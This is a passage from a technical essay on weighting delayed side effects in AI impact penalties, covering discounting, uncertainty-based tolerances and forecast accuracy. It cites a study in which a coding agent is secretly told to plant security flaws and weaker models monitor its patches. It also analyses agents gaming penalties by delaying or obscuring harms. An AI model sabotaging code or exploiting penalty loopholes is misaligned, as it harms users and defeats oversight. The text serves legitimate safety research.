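$$R(x; y) = \max_{\pi} P\big(N_\pi(x; y) < \infty\big)$$

$N_\pi(x; y)$ is the number of steps policy π takes to get from x to y. The formula gives the highest probability of ever reaching y from x, however long it takes, so a change that the agent can undo with certainty incurs no penalty, as in the vase world.

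For irreversible damage, the choice of $\gamma_r$ hardly matters. Krakovna and colleagues describe a world with two vases and four states: both whole, only the first broken, only the second broken, and both broken. If the agent breaks the first vase, it can never again reach two of the four states, the one with both whole and the one with only the second broken, so the deviation is 0.5 without discounting. With discounting, the deviation is $(1+\gamma_r)/4$, or 0.4975 at $\gamma_r = 0.99$.

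The two settings give very different results when recovery is slow. Suppose leaked solvent makes a well undrinkable for 10,000 steps before the water is clean again. At $\gamma_r = 0.99$, the states with clean water have a reachability of practically zero while the solvent is fresh, so the measure treats the damage as permanent. At $\gamma_r = 1$, their reachability is 1 and the leak incurs no penalty. The grass grows back too, so the agent is indifferent between the two routes. Undiscounted reachability doesn't measure how long people go without water, which is much of what full weight was supposed to count. Removing the discount from the stream of penalties wouldn't help, because each of the 10,000 penalties would be zero.

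The measure also ignores any negative reward the agent incurs on the way back. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a state that the agent can reach in one step, but only by incurring a large negative reward. Both versions of the measure count this state as easy to reach.

### When nobody knows the right rate

Suppose a designer accepts that some discount is justified, perhaps for a hazard like the removal of the drum, but doesn't know how large it should be. Averaging the possible rates seems natural, and it is a mistake. What multiplies a harm is the weight $e^{-rt}$, so the designer should average the weights:

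$$R(t) = \mathbb{E}\big[e^{-rt}\big], \qquad r_{\text{eff}}(t) = -\frac{1}{t}\ln R(t)$$

The effective rate $r_{\text{eff}}$ is the constant rate that would give the same weight at time t. If the true rate is equally likely to be 1% or 7% a year, the results are as follows.

| Delay in years | Weight at 1% | Weight at 7% | Average weight | Effective rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.497 | 0.701 | 3.56% |
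| 50 | 0.607 | 0.030 | 0.318 | 2.29% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.001 | 0.184 | 1.69% |
| 300 | 0.050 | 0.000 | 0.025 | 1.23% |

The effective rate starts near the 4% average and falls towards 1% as the delay grows. At long delays the 7% scenario contributes almost nothing, so the average weight is about half the weight at 1%. A flat 4% rate would make the weight ten times too small at 100 years and about 4,000 times too small at 300. If the rates are hazards, the same arithmetic shows that something that has lasted a century under an unknown hazard has almost certainly been facing the lower one.

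The economist Martin Weitzman published this argument in 1998, and in 2001 he applied it to the opinions of 2,160 economists about the correct rate. Governments also had other reasons for falling rates, including unease at how little weight a constant rate gives the far future. According to Greaves, the British government's 2003 guidance used 2% for years 126 to 200 and 1% after that. New Zealand Treasury (2024) warns that a falling rate generally makes decisions inconsistent over time, so a government would need institutions that make its decisions hard to reverse.

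A result by Sozou, also from 1998, covers a whole range of possible hazards. Fedus and colleagues brought it into reinforcement learning. Let the unknown hazard h have an exponential distribution with mean k, so that small hazards are likelier than large ones. The chance of surviving to time t is then

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-h/k}\,e^{-ht}\,dh = \frac{1}{1+kt}$$

This is hyperbolic discounting, the pattern that psychologists find in people, rats and pigeons. Its rate at time t is k/(1+kt), which falls towards zero. With a known hazard of 5% per step, the drum's leak at step 200 has a penalty of 0.002, and the agent buries the drum. With an unknown hazard whose mean is 5%, the weight is 1/11, the penalty is 4.5, and the agent takes route A. The agent buries any drum that leaks more than 76 steps later if the hazard is known, but only drums that leak more than 980 steps later if it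 is unknown.

Fedus and colleagues tested hyperbolic discounting in a toy world called Pathworld. The agent chooses one of several paths, where path i is $i^2$ steps long and ends with a reward of i. At the start of each run, the environment draws a hidden hazard from an exponential distribution with mean 0.05, and the agent may die on the way. An agent that discounted hyperbolically with the right k estimated the paths' values with a mean squared error of 0.002, compared with 0.566 for the best single γ.

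Hyperbolic discounting improved the agent's value estimates more than its decisions. An agent with γ = 0.975 misjudged the values but still chose the best path. When the hyperbolic agent assumed twice or half the true k, its error rose to 0.493 or 0.814, respectively, losing most of its advantage. On 19 Atari games, acting on hyperbolic values made no significant difference. The derivation doesn't depend on these results, but they give little reason to expect better behavior from a falling discount rate unless hazards vary and the agent must choose between near and distant outcomes.

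Averaging can also be applied to the ethical dispute. Suppose a designer gives a 10% probability to the view that the right discount rate is zero. The average weight then never falls below 0.1, so the penalty for the drum is at least 5 whether it leaks in two centuries or twenty, and the agent always takes route A. But averaging over moral views as one does over hazards is contested. Greaves says that Arrow and others (2014) reject it without giving an argument or proposing an alternative.

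### Present values or future values

In 2004 the economist Christian Gollier showed that Weitzman's reasoning seems to work equally well in reverse. Weitzman averages the present value of a later harm over the possible discount rates. One could instead carry the present cost forward to the date of the harm, average its future value, and compare that with the harm. The weight on the harm is then $1/\mathbb{E}[e^{rt}]$ instead of $\mathbb{E}[e^{-rt}]$. If rates of 1% and 7% are equally likely, the effective rate is 6.31% at 100 years and 6.77% at 300, so it rises towards the highest possible rate instead of falling towards the lowest.

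If each step of the drum example is a year, the leak in year 200 receives a penalty of 3.4 under the first method and less than 0.0001 under the second. The two methods lead to opposite choices of route, even though both are applied to the same beliefs.

According to Greaves, the puzzle arises because neither method is fundamental. The aim is to maximise expected value, so the designer should work out what a unit at each date is worth in each scenario, then average those values across scenarios. In general the result matches neither method, because a unit today may be worth more or less in a scenario with a high rate. Most participants in the later debate think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why and under exactly which conditions.

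The case for Weitzman's method is clearer when the discount in a side-effect penalty stands for a hazard. The dead grass is a harm of 1 in every scenario, but the leak does harm only if the drum is still there. The leak's expected harm is therefore its size times the average probability that the drum is still there, which is Weitzman's method. Gollier's method would increase the harm assigned to the grass most in the scenarios where somebody is most likely to remove the drum, and nothing in the example supports that.

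### Infinite totals

Giving distant side effects full weight brings back the infinite totals that a constant discount rate prevents in endless runs. Discount rates that fall over time don't solve this. The hyperbolic weights 1/(1+kt) shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so Fedus and colleagues restrict their method to runs with finite totals. Assigning a 10% chance to a zero discount rate also makes the sum infinite. Economists including Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond proved that, for infinite streams, treating all dates alike conflicts with other conditions that seem reasonable, and many authors consider this sufficient reason for a positive δ.

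Partha Dasgupta replies that even if the need for finite totals is a reason to discount, any positive rate will do, however small. A γ of 0.999999 makes all totals finite and leaves 99% of the weight at step 10,000. But it is a poor setting for a learning algorithm, because under the earlier guarantee, reducing an agent's errors to a thousandth of their original size could take about 6.9 million rounds, compared with 688 at γ = 0.99.

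Another reply replaces the total with a long-run average. Multiply the discounted sum of deviations $d_t$ by 1−γ, so that the weights add up to 1, and let γ approach 1. Krakovna and colleagues prove in an appendix, for their own measure, that the result is the value at which the sequence settles:

$$\lim_{\gamma\to 1}\,(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t d_t = \lim_{t\to\infty} d_t$$

One permanently broken vase now scores 1 and a hundred score 100, so the agent can compare them again. But anything temporary scores zero, even a flood that lasts a thousand years. In the drum example, where each harm counts only once, the long-run average is zero for both routes, so the penalty gives the agent no reason to avoid burying the drum.

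Comparing running totals works better here. Route A's expected total is 1 higher through step 199. From step 200 on, route B's is 49 higher and stays that way forever, so route A is better even if everything else in the two futures adds up to infinity. This method can't rank every pair of plans. For example, if one plan does a harm of 1 on every odd step and another does the same on every even step, the difference between their totals alternates between 1 and 0 forever. But a penalty only has to compare the plans the agent has. Gollier makes a similar point about public projects, where one can often tell that a change is an improvement without knowing whether a best plan exists.

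### A billion years of drifting planets

Full weight can also give absurd results in a finite world. Naiff and Goel describe an example from Stuart Armstrong that they call the orbit imbalance problem. An AI works out that its actions have pushed the Earth very slightly off balance, and that within a billion years the planets will be far from where they would have been. If the deviation measure counts displaced mass, killing every human is a trivial deviation by comparison. An agent that gave full weight to all dates might then accept any number of deaths to put the planets back on course.

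A tiny discount rate is enough to deal with the example. The Earth's mass is about 15 trillion times that of all human bodies together. Over a billion years, a discount of three millionths of a percent a year would cancel that ratio, while a leak in year 200 would keep more than 99.999% of its weight. The example therefore doesn't justify a discount factor of 0.99 or a rate of 3% a year.

A measure in kilograms gives the same absurd ranking for next week, since a cubic kilometer of rock weighs about seven times as much as everybody alive, so the argument isn't really about time either. Naiff and Goel conclude that the measure has to be about things that humans value, and about effects that the agent can to some extent predict. The AI in the example can estimate the drift, so only the first condition helps here. For relative reachability, the designer could meet that condition as Krakovna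 and colleagues suggest, by giving more weight to some states than to others and learning the weights from human feedback.

This gives up part of the original hope of avoiding side effects without first teaching the agent what people care about. Naiff and Goel think the remaining task is easier than learning human values in full, because people who disagree about whether an event is good can still agree that it is big. They also suggest a cautious rule that counts an act as impactful if it is impactful to any human. But under that rule, one person who cares about planetary orbits for their own sake would bring the problem back.

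If the measure counts harm to people, the drift matters only if people are still alive to be harmed. At Stern's extinction risk of 0.1% a year, the chance that humanity lasts 10,000 years is below 0.005%, and the chance that it lasts a billion years is effectively zero. The drift's weight then falls sharply because people are unlikely to be there, rather than because the harm is far in the future. But this reduction holds only if the extinction risk is known. A designer who allows a 1% chance that humanity will last a billion years has to give the drift at least 1% of its full weight.

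## The case for tolerances that change with uncertainty

If every date has full weight, nothing protects the agent from a bad forecast about step 200. A discount offers some protection, but it also reduces the penalty for distant effects that the agent can predict well. A designer could instead vary the tolerance (the deviation that the agent may cause without penalty) according to how uncertain the forecast is for each date.

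Write $\hat d_t$ for the deviation that the agent's model forecasts at step t, and $\sigma_t$ for the standard deviation of that forecast, which measures how widely the possible values spread around it. The designer picks a number k and can then use it in two opposite ways:

$$\text{loosening: } \lambda \max(\hat d_t - k\sigma_t,\, 0) \qquad\qquad \text{tightening: } \lambda\,(\hat d_t + k\sigma_t)$$

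The loosening rule penalizes the agent only for deviation that can be distinguished from noise, while the tightening rule penalizes it for both the predicted deviation and the uncertainty in that prediction.

Loosening the tolerance as uncertainty grows reduces the penalty an agent receives for measurement noise. Suppose an agent changes nothing, but a sensor reads the deviation with a random error whose standard deviation, σ, is 1. If the measure takes absolute values, errors in both directions count against the agent, at about 0.8 per step on average. Over 200 steps at λ = 1, this harmless agent loses about 160. If the measure counts only the part of a reading beyond 2σ, the expected loss drops to about 3.4.

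### The drum under both rules

The drum does a harm of 100 or 0 with equal probability, so its expected harm is 50 and its standard deviation is also 50. At k = 1, the loosening rule charges nothing for route B and the tightening rule charges 100. Route A does a certain harm of 1 and costs 1 under both rules. The agent therefore buries the drum under the loosening rule and uses the hot wash under the tightening rule. Other leak probabilities give the following penalties for route B:

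| Chance of a leak | Expected harm | Standard deviation | Loosening, k = 1 | Tightening, k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 30 | 60 | 120 |
| 50% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 |
| 10% | 10 | 30 | 0 | 40 |
| 1% | 1 | 10 | 0 | 11 |
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1 | 0 | 1.01 |

An agent that minimizes expected harm buries the drum when the chance of a leak is below 1%. The loosening rule raises this threshold to about 51%, and the tightening rule lowers it to about 0.01%.

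The result depends on what σ measures. The σ of 50 is the spread of the outcome, which would remain even if everyone knew that the chance of a leak was exactly 0.5. The designer could instead use the spread of the estimate. If the chance might be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 with equal probability, the expected harm has a standard deviation of about 17. The penalty under the loosening rule is then 33, and the agent takes route A. Subtracting the outcome's spread is hard to defend, because it treats a serious risk as if it were sensor noise.

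Loosening the tolerance as uncertainty grows also rewards ignorance, even when the tolerance depends on the estimate's spread. At k = 2, an agent that knows the chance of a leak is between 0.2 and 0.8 gets a penalty of 15 for burying the drum, while an agent that knows nothing, and allows for any chance from 0 to 1, gets a penalty of 0. If the tolerance depends on the outcome's spread instead, the agent would even turn down free information. If it could X-ray the drum to learn for certain whether it will leak, it would find a flaw half the time and take route A for a penalty of 1, so its expected penalty would be 0.5. Without the X-ray, its penalty would be 0.

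The tightening rule gives the agent a reason to use the X-ray, which lowers its expected penalty from 1 to 0.5. But tightening can also stop the agent from doing anything. Suppose an action has no side effect on average, but makes the future slightly less predictable, with a standard deviation of $0.1\sqrt{t}$ at step t. Over 200 steps at k = 1, the uncertainty alone adds up to a penalty of 189, so the agent refuses any task worth less than that. Doing nothing has no penalty, because the agent is then comparing the baseline with itself.

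### The radiation limit at Yucca Mountain

US nuclear waste regulations include a loosening rule. In 1987 Congress chose Yucca Mountain, Nevada, as the only site to study for burying the country's spent reactor fuel. The government planned to put 70,000 tonnes of waste in tunnels 1,000 feet underground. The containers would eventually fail, and groundwater would carry radioactive material towards the town of Amargosa Valley. In 1992 Congress told the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a radiation limit "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences.

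The academy reported in 1995 that the danger might not peak for tens or hundreds of thousands of years. It also judged the site's geology predictable for about a million years. It therefore recommended testing the repository at the time of greatest risk, and found no scientific basis for stopping at 10,000 years.

EPA set a horizon cutoff at 10,000 years anyway. Its 2001 rule allowed the most exposed neighbours a dose of 15 millirem a year until then. (Americans receive roughly 300 millirem a year from natural sources.) The Energy Department, which would run the site, had to calculate the later peak dose, but no limit applied to it. According to the D.C. Circuit (2004), the federal appeals court in Washington, the agency argued that although models can produce figures for such distant times, the figures are not reliable enough to support a decision. It also argued that many other countries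 used 10,000 years, and that a shorter period draws attention to what engineers can control.

The D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year cutoff because EPA had "unabashedly rejected" the academy's findings. The ruling is based on the wording of the 1992 law and doesn't settle whether 10,000 years is a reasonable limit in general. The court added that the case might have been very different if EPA had started from the peak dose and then adjusted the rule for policy reasons.

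EPA did roughly that in its revision. *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) keeps the limit at 15 millirem a year for the first 10,000 years and sets it at 100 millirem a year from then until a million years after disposal. Gitlin (2008), in *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, described the standard as the first federal attempt to regulate public health so far ahead. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Implementation of a Dose Standard After 10,000 Years* (2009) added the later limit to the licensing rules.

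The agency's 2005 draft was looser, proposing a limit of 350 millirem for the later period and a test based on the median forecast instead of the mean, so that a few extreme results would not decide the outcome. The choice of statistic matters a great deal for rare disasters. If the drum had a 49% chance of leaking, its mean harm would be 49 and its median harm 0. Commenters objected that a median would give little weight to high-dose scenarios, and the final rule uses the mean throughout.

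### Why the later limit is higher

EPA's main reason was that the range of forecast doses widens with time, and the agency tried to measure by how much. It used a simplified model of the site and assumed just enough failed containers to give a mean dose of 15 millirem at year 10,000. It then ran the model to the peak dose with no further failures. The gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the forecast dose grew about a hundredfold. EPA argued that with a spread that wide, a model can't be used to meaningfully distinguish a repository that meets a 15-millirem limit from one that slightly exceeds it.

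This explains why the agency raised the limit, but not why it chose 100 millirem. A tolerance proportional to the spread would have grown from 15 to about 1,500 millirem, five times the natural background. International bodies recommend 100 millirem as the most that a member of the public should receive today in total from all artificial sources except medical treatment. EPA estimates that this dose carries a yearly risk of fatal cancer of about 1 in 17,000, compared with 1 in 116,000 for 15 millirem. So the Yucca Mountain rule loosens with uncertainty but has a ceiling based on health, which the kσ formula lacks.

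The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (2005) argued in *Mortgaging the Future* that the draft rule removed a guarantee of equal protection. After the final rule, Kevin Kamps of the campaign group Beyond Nuclear told the Las Vegas Sun that all generations are of equal importance. EPA replied that it accepts an obligation to later generations, but that nobody agrees on what the obligation requires over such periods, and that a limit considered safe today can't be unfair to them. This reply is weaker than it looks, because people today get both the 100 millirem limit on their total exposure and a stricter limit on exposure from a waste site. People in year 20,000 would get only the 100 millirem limit, and exposure from the waste site alone could reach it.

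The State of Nevada raised a more technical objection in its *Petition for Review* (2008), which asked the same court to overturn the new rule. Nevada argued that a higher limit makes sense only if uncertainty always leads the model to overstate the dose, and that uncertainty could just as well lead the model to understate it.

The agency has a partial answer. Doses can't go below zero but can be very large, so the mean of a forecast tends to rise as the forecast widens, even if the median stays the same. For example, if a forecast is lognormal (the natural logarithm of the dose follows a bell curve) with a median of 10 millirem, the mean is 11 millirem when the logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.5, and 74 millirem when the standard deviation is 2. The repository would pass a 15-millirem test on the mean in the first case and fail it in the second. But people might really receive the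 high doses that raise the mean to 74, so an expected-harm calculation should include them.

Nevada also complained that the rule counts the same uncertainty several times. The same uncertainty does enter the rule more than once, because the agency raised the limit and also told the licensing body to allow for greater uncertainty when judging whether a forecast meets it. No court has ruled on these arguments. According to the Nevada Agency for Nuclear Projects' *Legal Cases*, the suit is on hold because Congress has stopped funding the project. Patteson reported in *Why Trump is now looking beyond Yucca Mountain for storing nuclear waste* (2026) that the site was still unfinished and abandoned in August 2026.

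The two-step limit is still much stricter than the cutoff it replaced. EPA thinks it very unlikely that a repository could exceed 15 millirem in the first 10,000 years without also exceeding 100 later, so the later limit may decide whether the design passes. In a side-effect penalty, a designer might copy the numbers and tolerate harms of up to 15 through step 100 and up to 100 after that. The drum's expected harm of 50 would then incur a penalty if the leak came at step 90 but not if it came at step 200, and in the second case the agent would have no reason to prefer route A. The agent could again gain by delaying a harm past step 100, but only if the harm was below 100, whereas a cutoff would let it avoid the penalty for a harm of any size.

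### Margins that grow with the spread

Control engineers, who design the systems that steer aircraft and run chemical plants, often use uncertainty in the opposite direction. One of their tools is the chance constraint, which requires a quantity x to stay below a limit L with at least a given probability:

$$P(x_t \le L) \ge 1-\varepsilon \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \hat x_t + z_{1-\varepsilon}\,\sigma_t \le L$$

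The second form holds when forecast errors follow a normal distribution. It is a tightening rule in which k depends on ε, the risk the designer accepts. For ε = 5%, k = z = 1.645. A designer who knows the mean and standard deviation but not the shape of the distribution needs a k of 4.36 for the same guarantee.

Suppose an agent runs a cooling system that takes water from a pond and returns it. The side effect is the rise in the pond's level above where it would otherwise be, and a rise of more than 20 cm floods the nests on the bank. The agent aims to store as much water in the pond as it can. Each day the pumps miss their target by a random amount with a standard deviation of 2 cm. If nobody corrects these errors, they accumulate, and the standard deviation of the total error after $t$ days is $2\sqrt{t}$ cm. The highest rise the agent may plan for is then 20 cm minus 1.645 of these standard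 deviations.

If the agent measures the level every day and corrects half of any deviation from the plan, tomorrow's error is half of today's plus one new pump error. The error's standard deviation then settles at $2/\sqrt{1-0.25}$, or 2.3 cm.

| Day | Highest planned rise, no correction | Highest planned rise, daily correction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.7 cm | 16.7 cm |
| 4 | 13.4 cm | 16.2 cm |
| 9 | 10.1 cm | 16.2 cm |
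| 25 | 3.6 cm | 16.2 cm |
| 37 | 0 cm | 16.2 cm |

Without correction, the agent can't plan to store any water beyond day 36. With correction, the margin hardly grows after the first few days.

Tube-based predictive control builds a planning method on this idea. The tube is a band around the planned path that the real path never leaves. In the strict form of the method, the designer works with the largest possible error instead of a probability. Suppose the pumps are never off by more than 4 cm a day. With half the error corrected daily, the total error can't exceed 4 + 2 + 1 + …, or 8 cm. Without corrections, it could reach the full 20 cm limit in five days. The controller takes 8 cm off the limit and plans the next several days so that the planned rise stays below 12 cm. It carries out only the first day of the plan, together with that day's correction, then measures the level and plans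 again. It must also reserve enough pumping capacity for a 4 cm correction, which leaves less for the task.

Chance constraints have two weaknesses that matter for side effects. First, a 5% risk each day becomes a large risk over a hundred days if the plan stays close to the limit. To keep the total below 5%, the designer can allow 0.05% a day, which raises k to 3.29 and the margin in the corrected case from 3.8 to 7.6 cm. Second, the constraint doesn't account for how bad a violation would be. If the drum had a 4% chance of leaking, burying it would satisfy a 5% constraint whether the leak killed some grass or poisoned a city.

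### Correction, reversibility and who bears the error

The margin for the pond stays small because somebody measures the level and pumps water back out every day, but nobody does anything similar for the drum. Suppose the agent could leave a sensor that gives warning of a leak 95% of the time, and that somebody then digs up the drum, which counts as 5 units of harm. The expected harm of route B falls from 50 to 4.9 and its standard deviation from 50 to 15. At k = 1, the tightened penalty falls from 100 to 20. Route A is still better, but most of the reason for caution is gone. The calculation is valid only if a person or system will respond to the warning long after the agent has finished its task.

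Reversibility matters for the same reason. If a robot wrongly dismisses a forecast that it will scuff the floor, somebody can polish the floor later, and a loosening rule has prevented many needless refusals. But finding out later doesn't help much if the dismissed forecast was of poisoned groundwater. A designer could therefore loosen the tolerance for effects that someone will notice and can easily undo, and tighten it for the rest.

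An agent that searches through many plans has another reason to tighten its tolerance. Suppose it considers a thousand burial sites, each with a true expected harm of 50, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 16. The lowest estimate will on average be about 52 below the truth, so the chosen site will look harmless and the agent will prefer it to the hot wash. Adding 3.2 standard deviations to each estimate brings that site's estimate back to about 50, while loosening the tolerance would make the mistake worse.

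The two rules also harm different people when they are wrong. The people who drink the groundwater suffer if a loosening rule is wrong, while the user loses time or a finished task if a tightening rule is wrong. In *Academy Recommendations on the Proposed Yucca Mountain Waste Repository*, Shrader-Frechette asks what risk assessors should do when they can't minimize both missed dangers and false alarms. For side effects, it seems relevant that people living near the drum in 200 years can't complain now, while the user can complain and ask for a lower k.

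This favours tightening the limit only if doing nothing is safe. At Yucca Mountain, the alternative to burial is to keep the waste in stores that need guarding, and EPA cites an international committee's warning that future societies may neglect them. A limit too strict for any repository to meet would leave the waste in those stores. A side-effect penalty can favour inaction in the same way, even when inaction is dangerous, because doing nothing has no deviation and no spread by definition.

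For example, suppose the solvent is in an old tank that will leak with probability 0.9 if left alone, again for a harm of 100. Moving it into the drum lowers the probability to 0.5, so the expected change in harm compared with inaction is −40. If the two leaks are independent, the standard deviation of the difference is 58, so at k = 1 the tightening rule gives the agent a penalty of 18 for an action that makes people safer. The agent leaves the solvent in the tank unless the task reward outweighs the penalty. To avoid this, the designer would have to apply the same caution to the forecast for inaction.

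### Setting the threshold from data

So far k and λ have been numbers that the designer picks. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the penalty weight from observed harm. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, adapts AUP by replacing the auxiliary goals with a panel of overseers, which can be smaller AI models. Each overseer scores every action the agent proposes. The penalty is the sum of the differences between those scores and the scores for a cautious default action. After each decision, the system observes a loss $\ell_t$ between 0 and 1 and updates the weight:

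$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta\,(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

Here α is the average loss that the designer will accept and η is the step size. With α = 0.05 and η = 0.3, a harmful decision raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. One harmful decision therefore offsets nineteen harmless ones, which pulls the long-run rate of harmful decisions towards one in twenty. The guarantee holds however situations arise, provided that the default action is harmless and a high enough λ makes the agent choose it.

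Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 programming problems. A coding agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to plant a security flaw in the most thorough one. Ten weaker models reviewed each patch. The default was the patch written with the least effort. With a target of 5%, the system accepted a flawed patch on 5.0% of the problems, and with a target of 10%, on 9.7%. Limiting flawed patches also meant solving fewer problems. At the 5% target, the accepted patches solved 14.3% of the problems. Always taking the most thorough patch solved 29.0%, but that patch was flawed 55.0% of the time. Always taking the default solved 12.0%.

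The method sets the weight from past losses, not from the spread of a forecast. One λ applies to every action, whether its harm would come at once or 200 steps later. The method accounts for delay only as late reporting of losses. If every loss is reported within D steps, the bound on the average loss after t steps increases by D/(t+1). For D = 200, that adds about 66 percentage points after 300 decisions and 1 point after 20,000. An agent that buried one drum per step would bury 200 before the first report arrived, and about 100 of them would leak. Overman and Bayati consider the method poorly suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

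A designer who wanted a separate tolerance for each delay could set it from recorded forecast errors. With 99 past forecasts made 200 steps ahead, the 95th smallest error gives a margin that covers the next forecast's error at least 95% of the time, provided the new case resembles the old ones. A 95% margin of this kind requires at least 19 records. The method is practical for an agent that repeats the same job every day and can check the results. No such records exist for the later limit at Yucca Mountain, so EPA had to take the spread from a model of the site.

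## How fast forecasts of side effects lose accuracy

Every rule for weighting distant side effects depends on an assumption about how accurate forecasts are. A discount factor of 0.99 suits a forecast with a 1% chance of becoming useless at each step. A cutoff at step 200 suits a forecast that is accurate up to that step and useless afterwards. Giving every date full weight requires probabilities that stay right on average however far ahead they reach. Researchers have tested how accurate forecasts remain at longer horizons in machine learning, meteorology, environmental assessment and world politics.

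### How an error grows inside a learned model

An agent with a learned model looks ahead by predicting one step, treating the prediction as the new state, and predicting again. Suppose each prediction adds a new error of at most ε, and the environment's own dynamics multiply any existing error by at most L per step. After H steps, the total error is at most

$$\varepsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{H-1}) = \varepsilon\,\frac{L^H - 1}{L - 1}$$

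or simply εH if L is 1. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a rougher form of this bound and warns that long rollouts can amplify small errors very quickly unless the dynamics shrink them. With ε at 0.01, the bound is as follows:

| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 19 million |

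With L at 0.9, old errors shrink over time, as they do for the pond whose level the agent corrects every day. With L at 1.1, they grow exponentially, although a real error stops growing once the prediction is no better than a randomly chosen state. A tester who checked only single steps would find the same error of 0.01 in all three environments.

Better training lowers ε but doesn't change the environment. At L = 1.1, halving ε adds only about seven steps. Lambert and Pister (2022), in *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, varied the system, the data and the training, using both simulated and real-world data. They found that the system's dynamics had the strongest influence on the shape and size of long-range errors. A sensible horizon therefore depends more on what the agent is forecasting than on how good its model is.

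### Language models as forecasters

Many current agents act through text, so a language model can serve as their model of the environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to predict the environment's next response in three text games and a simulated web shop. One of these models predicted 99.9% of single steps exactly in a game about household chores, 98.6% in one about science experiments, 70.6% in a text adventure and 79.1% in the shop.

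In a test of longer runs, other AI agents attempted whole tasks inside the model, and their actions were then replayed in the real environment. The replayed actions succeeded 96%, 91% and 92% as often as actions chosen in the real environment in the three games, but only 67% as often in the shop. The model therefore did worse on the text adventure than on the shop for single steps, but much better over whole tasks. Many of its single-step errors in the text adventure were probably harmless, since the same state can be worded in several ways, while the shop's search results are too varied to predict.

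These are good results for planning, but they are weaker evidence about side effects. A model could leave a vase in the room out of its predictions and still get a perfect score, as long as the task didn't involve the vase.

*From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter measure and a harder environment, the board game Diplomacy. Seven players secretly write orders for their armies and fleets, and all the orders take effect at the same time. The model had to predict the whole next board, so one misplaced unit counted as a failure. After training on recorded games, the best model was right 65.1% of the time when it saw every player's orders, but only 20.8% when it saw just one player's. In the phases when units move and fight, its accuracy with one player's orders was 1.8%. Scored unit by unit, the model got 84.3 out of 100 without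 the other players' orders, while a forecast that nothing would change got 81.5. Larger models and longer histories helped little.

If a forecast had an independent 20.8% chance of getting the board right in each round, it would have a 0.04% chance of getting five rounds in a row right. But a penalty depends only on the difference between the board where the agent acts and the board where it does nothing. The other players have already written their orders for the current round, so those orders are the same in both cases and some of the errors cancel. From the next round on, the other players react to what the agent did, so their orders can differ between the two cases and the errors no longer cancel in this way.

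Ni and colleagues also used records from Polymarket, a betting exchange, to test whether a model could predict if a price would rise, fall or stay the same over an hour. Hiding the other traders' orders lowered accuracy only from 65.5% to 60.2%. The agent's own order was often large enough to drive the price, which made the result easier to predict.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports that when a model working as an agent in a computer terminal explicitly predicted the next response, it was right 69.9% of the time, and 78.3% after training to predict environments. Both figures are for predictions one step ahead. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a test in physical settings on which leading models did little better than chance at reasoning several steps ahead, while people remained highly accurate.

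### Letting uncertainty set the rollout length

If accuracy varies this much, the agent could choose the length of each rollout itself. A common way to do this is with an ensemble, a group of models trained separately on the same task. The agent starts all of them from the same state and continues the rollout until their predictions differ by more than some threshold. The rollout might last 50 steps in a familiar room but only three beside a machine the agent has never seen. The earlier agent used the same principle, but with a learned estimate of its model's error around each state instead of an ensemble.

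Stopping a rollout early is cautious when an agent plans towards a reward, because the agent ignores gains it can't be sure of, but it can be reckless in a side-effect penalty, where the agent ignores uncertain harm. Suppose the ensemble agrees about hot water on grass but disagrees about how steel rusts in this soil from step 30 onwards. The rollout for route B stops at step 30 with the drum still intact, so the agent buries it. A designer who uses this method needs to add a penalty for the part of the future the rollout left out. Otherwise the agent has a reason to prefer actions whose effects it predicts badly, as it does under a loosening tolerance.

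*MLE-World* (2026) instead uses uncertainty to decide when to test a prediction. Its model predicts whether a machine-learning program will run cleanly or crash, and how. The agent trusts the prediction if the model gives the most likely outcome a high enough probability. Otherwise, it runs the program. This rule is sensible when a trial uses only computing time. An agent could test a file deletion on a copy of the disk, but it can't resolve uncertainty about the drum by burying it and waiting.

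### Two weeks of weather

The limit of about two weeks on weather forecasts dates back to a 1966 report, in which small errors in a simulated atmosphere doubled every five days. A model that Edward Lorenz published in 1969 gave a doubling time of two to three days. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* describes the limit as a reasonable extrapolation from early models rather than a result of fundamental physics.

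If an initial error of 1% doubles every two days, it reaches 100% in 2 × log₂(100) days, or about 13. Making the initial measurements ten times as accurate adds 2 × log₂(10) days, or less than seven.

In *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (2019), Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that the real gain from more accurate starting data is even smaller. They used the model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) to run ten 20-day simulations from each of six dates, with starting states that differed by about as much as present-day measurement errors. They then repeated the simulations with differences a tenth as large. The simulations reached their maximum divergence after 10 to 12 days in the first set and 14 to 15 days in the second, so a tenfold improvement delayed this point by three to five days. In a single pair of runs with a finer American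 model, the differences grew in much the same way.

The equation they fitted to these results explains the shortfall. If e is the error as a share of its maximum, then

$$\frac{de}{dt} = (a\,e + b)(1 - e)$$

The term ae is ordinary exponential growth, and the factor 1−e slows it near the maximum. The constant b stands for errors that keep rising from small-scale processes such as thunderstorms, even when the starting measurements are almost perfect. To see its effect, take a two-day doubling time, set b at 0.035% a day for illustration, and ignore the slowdown near the end:

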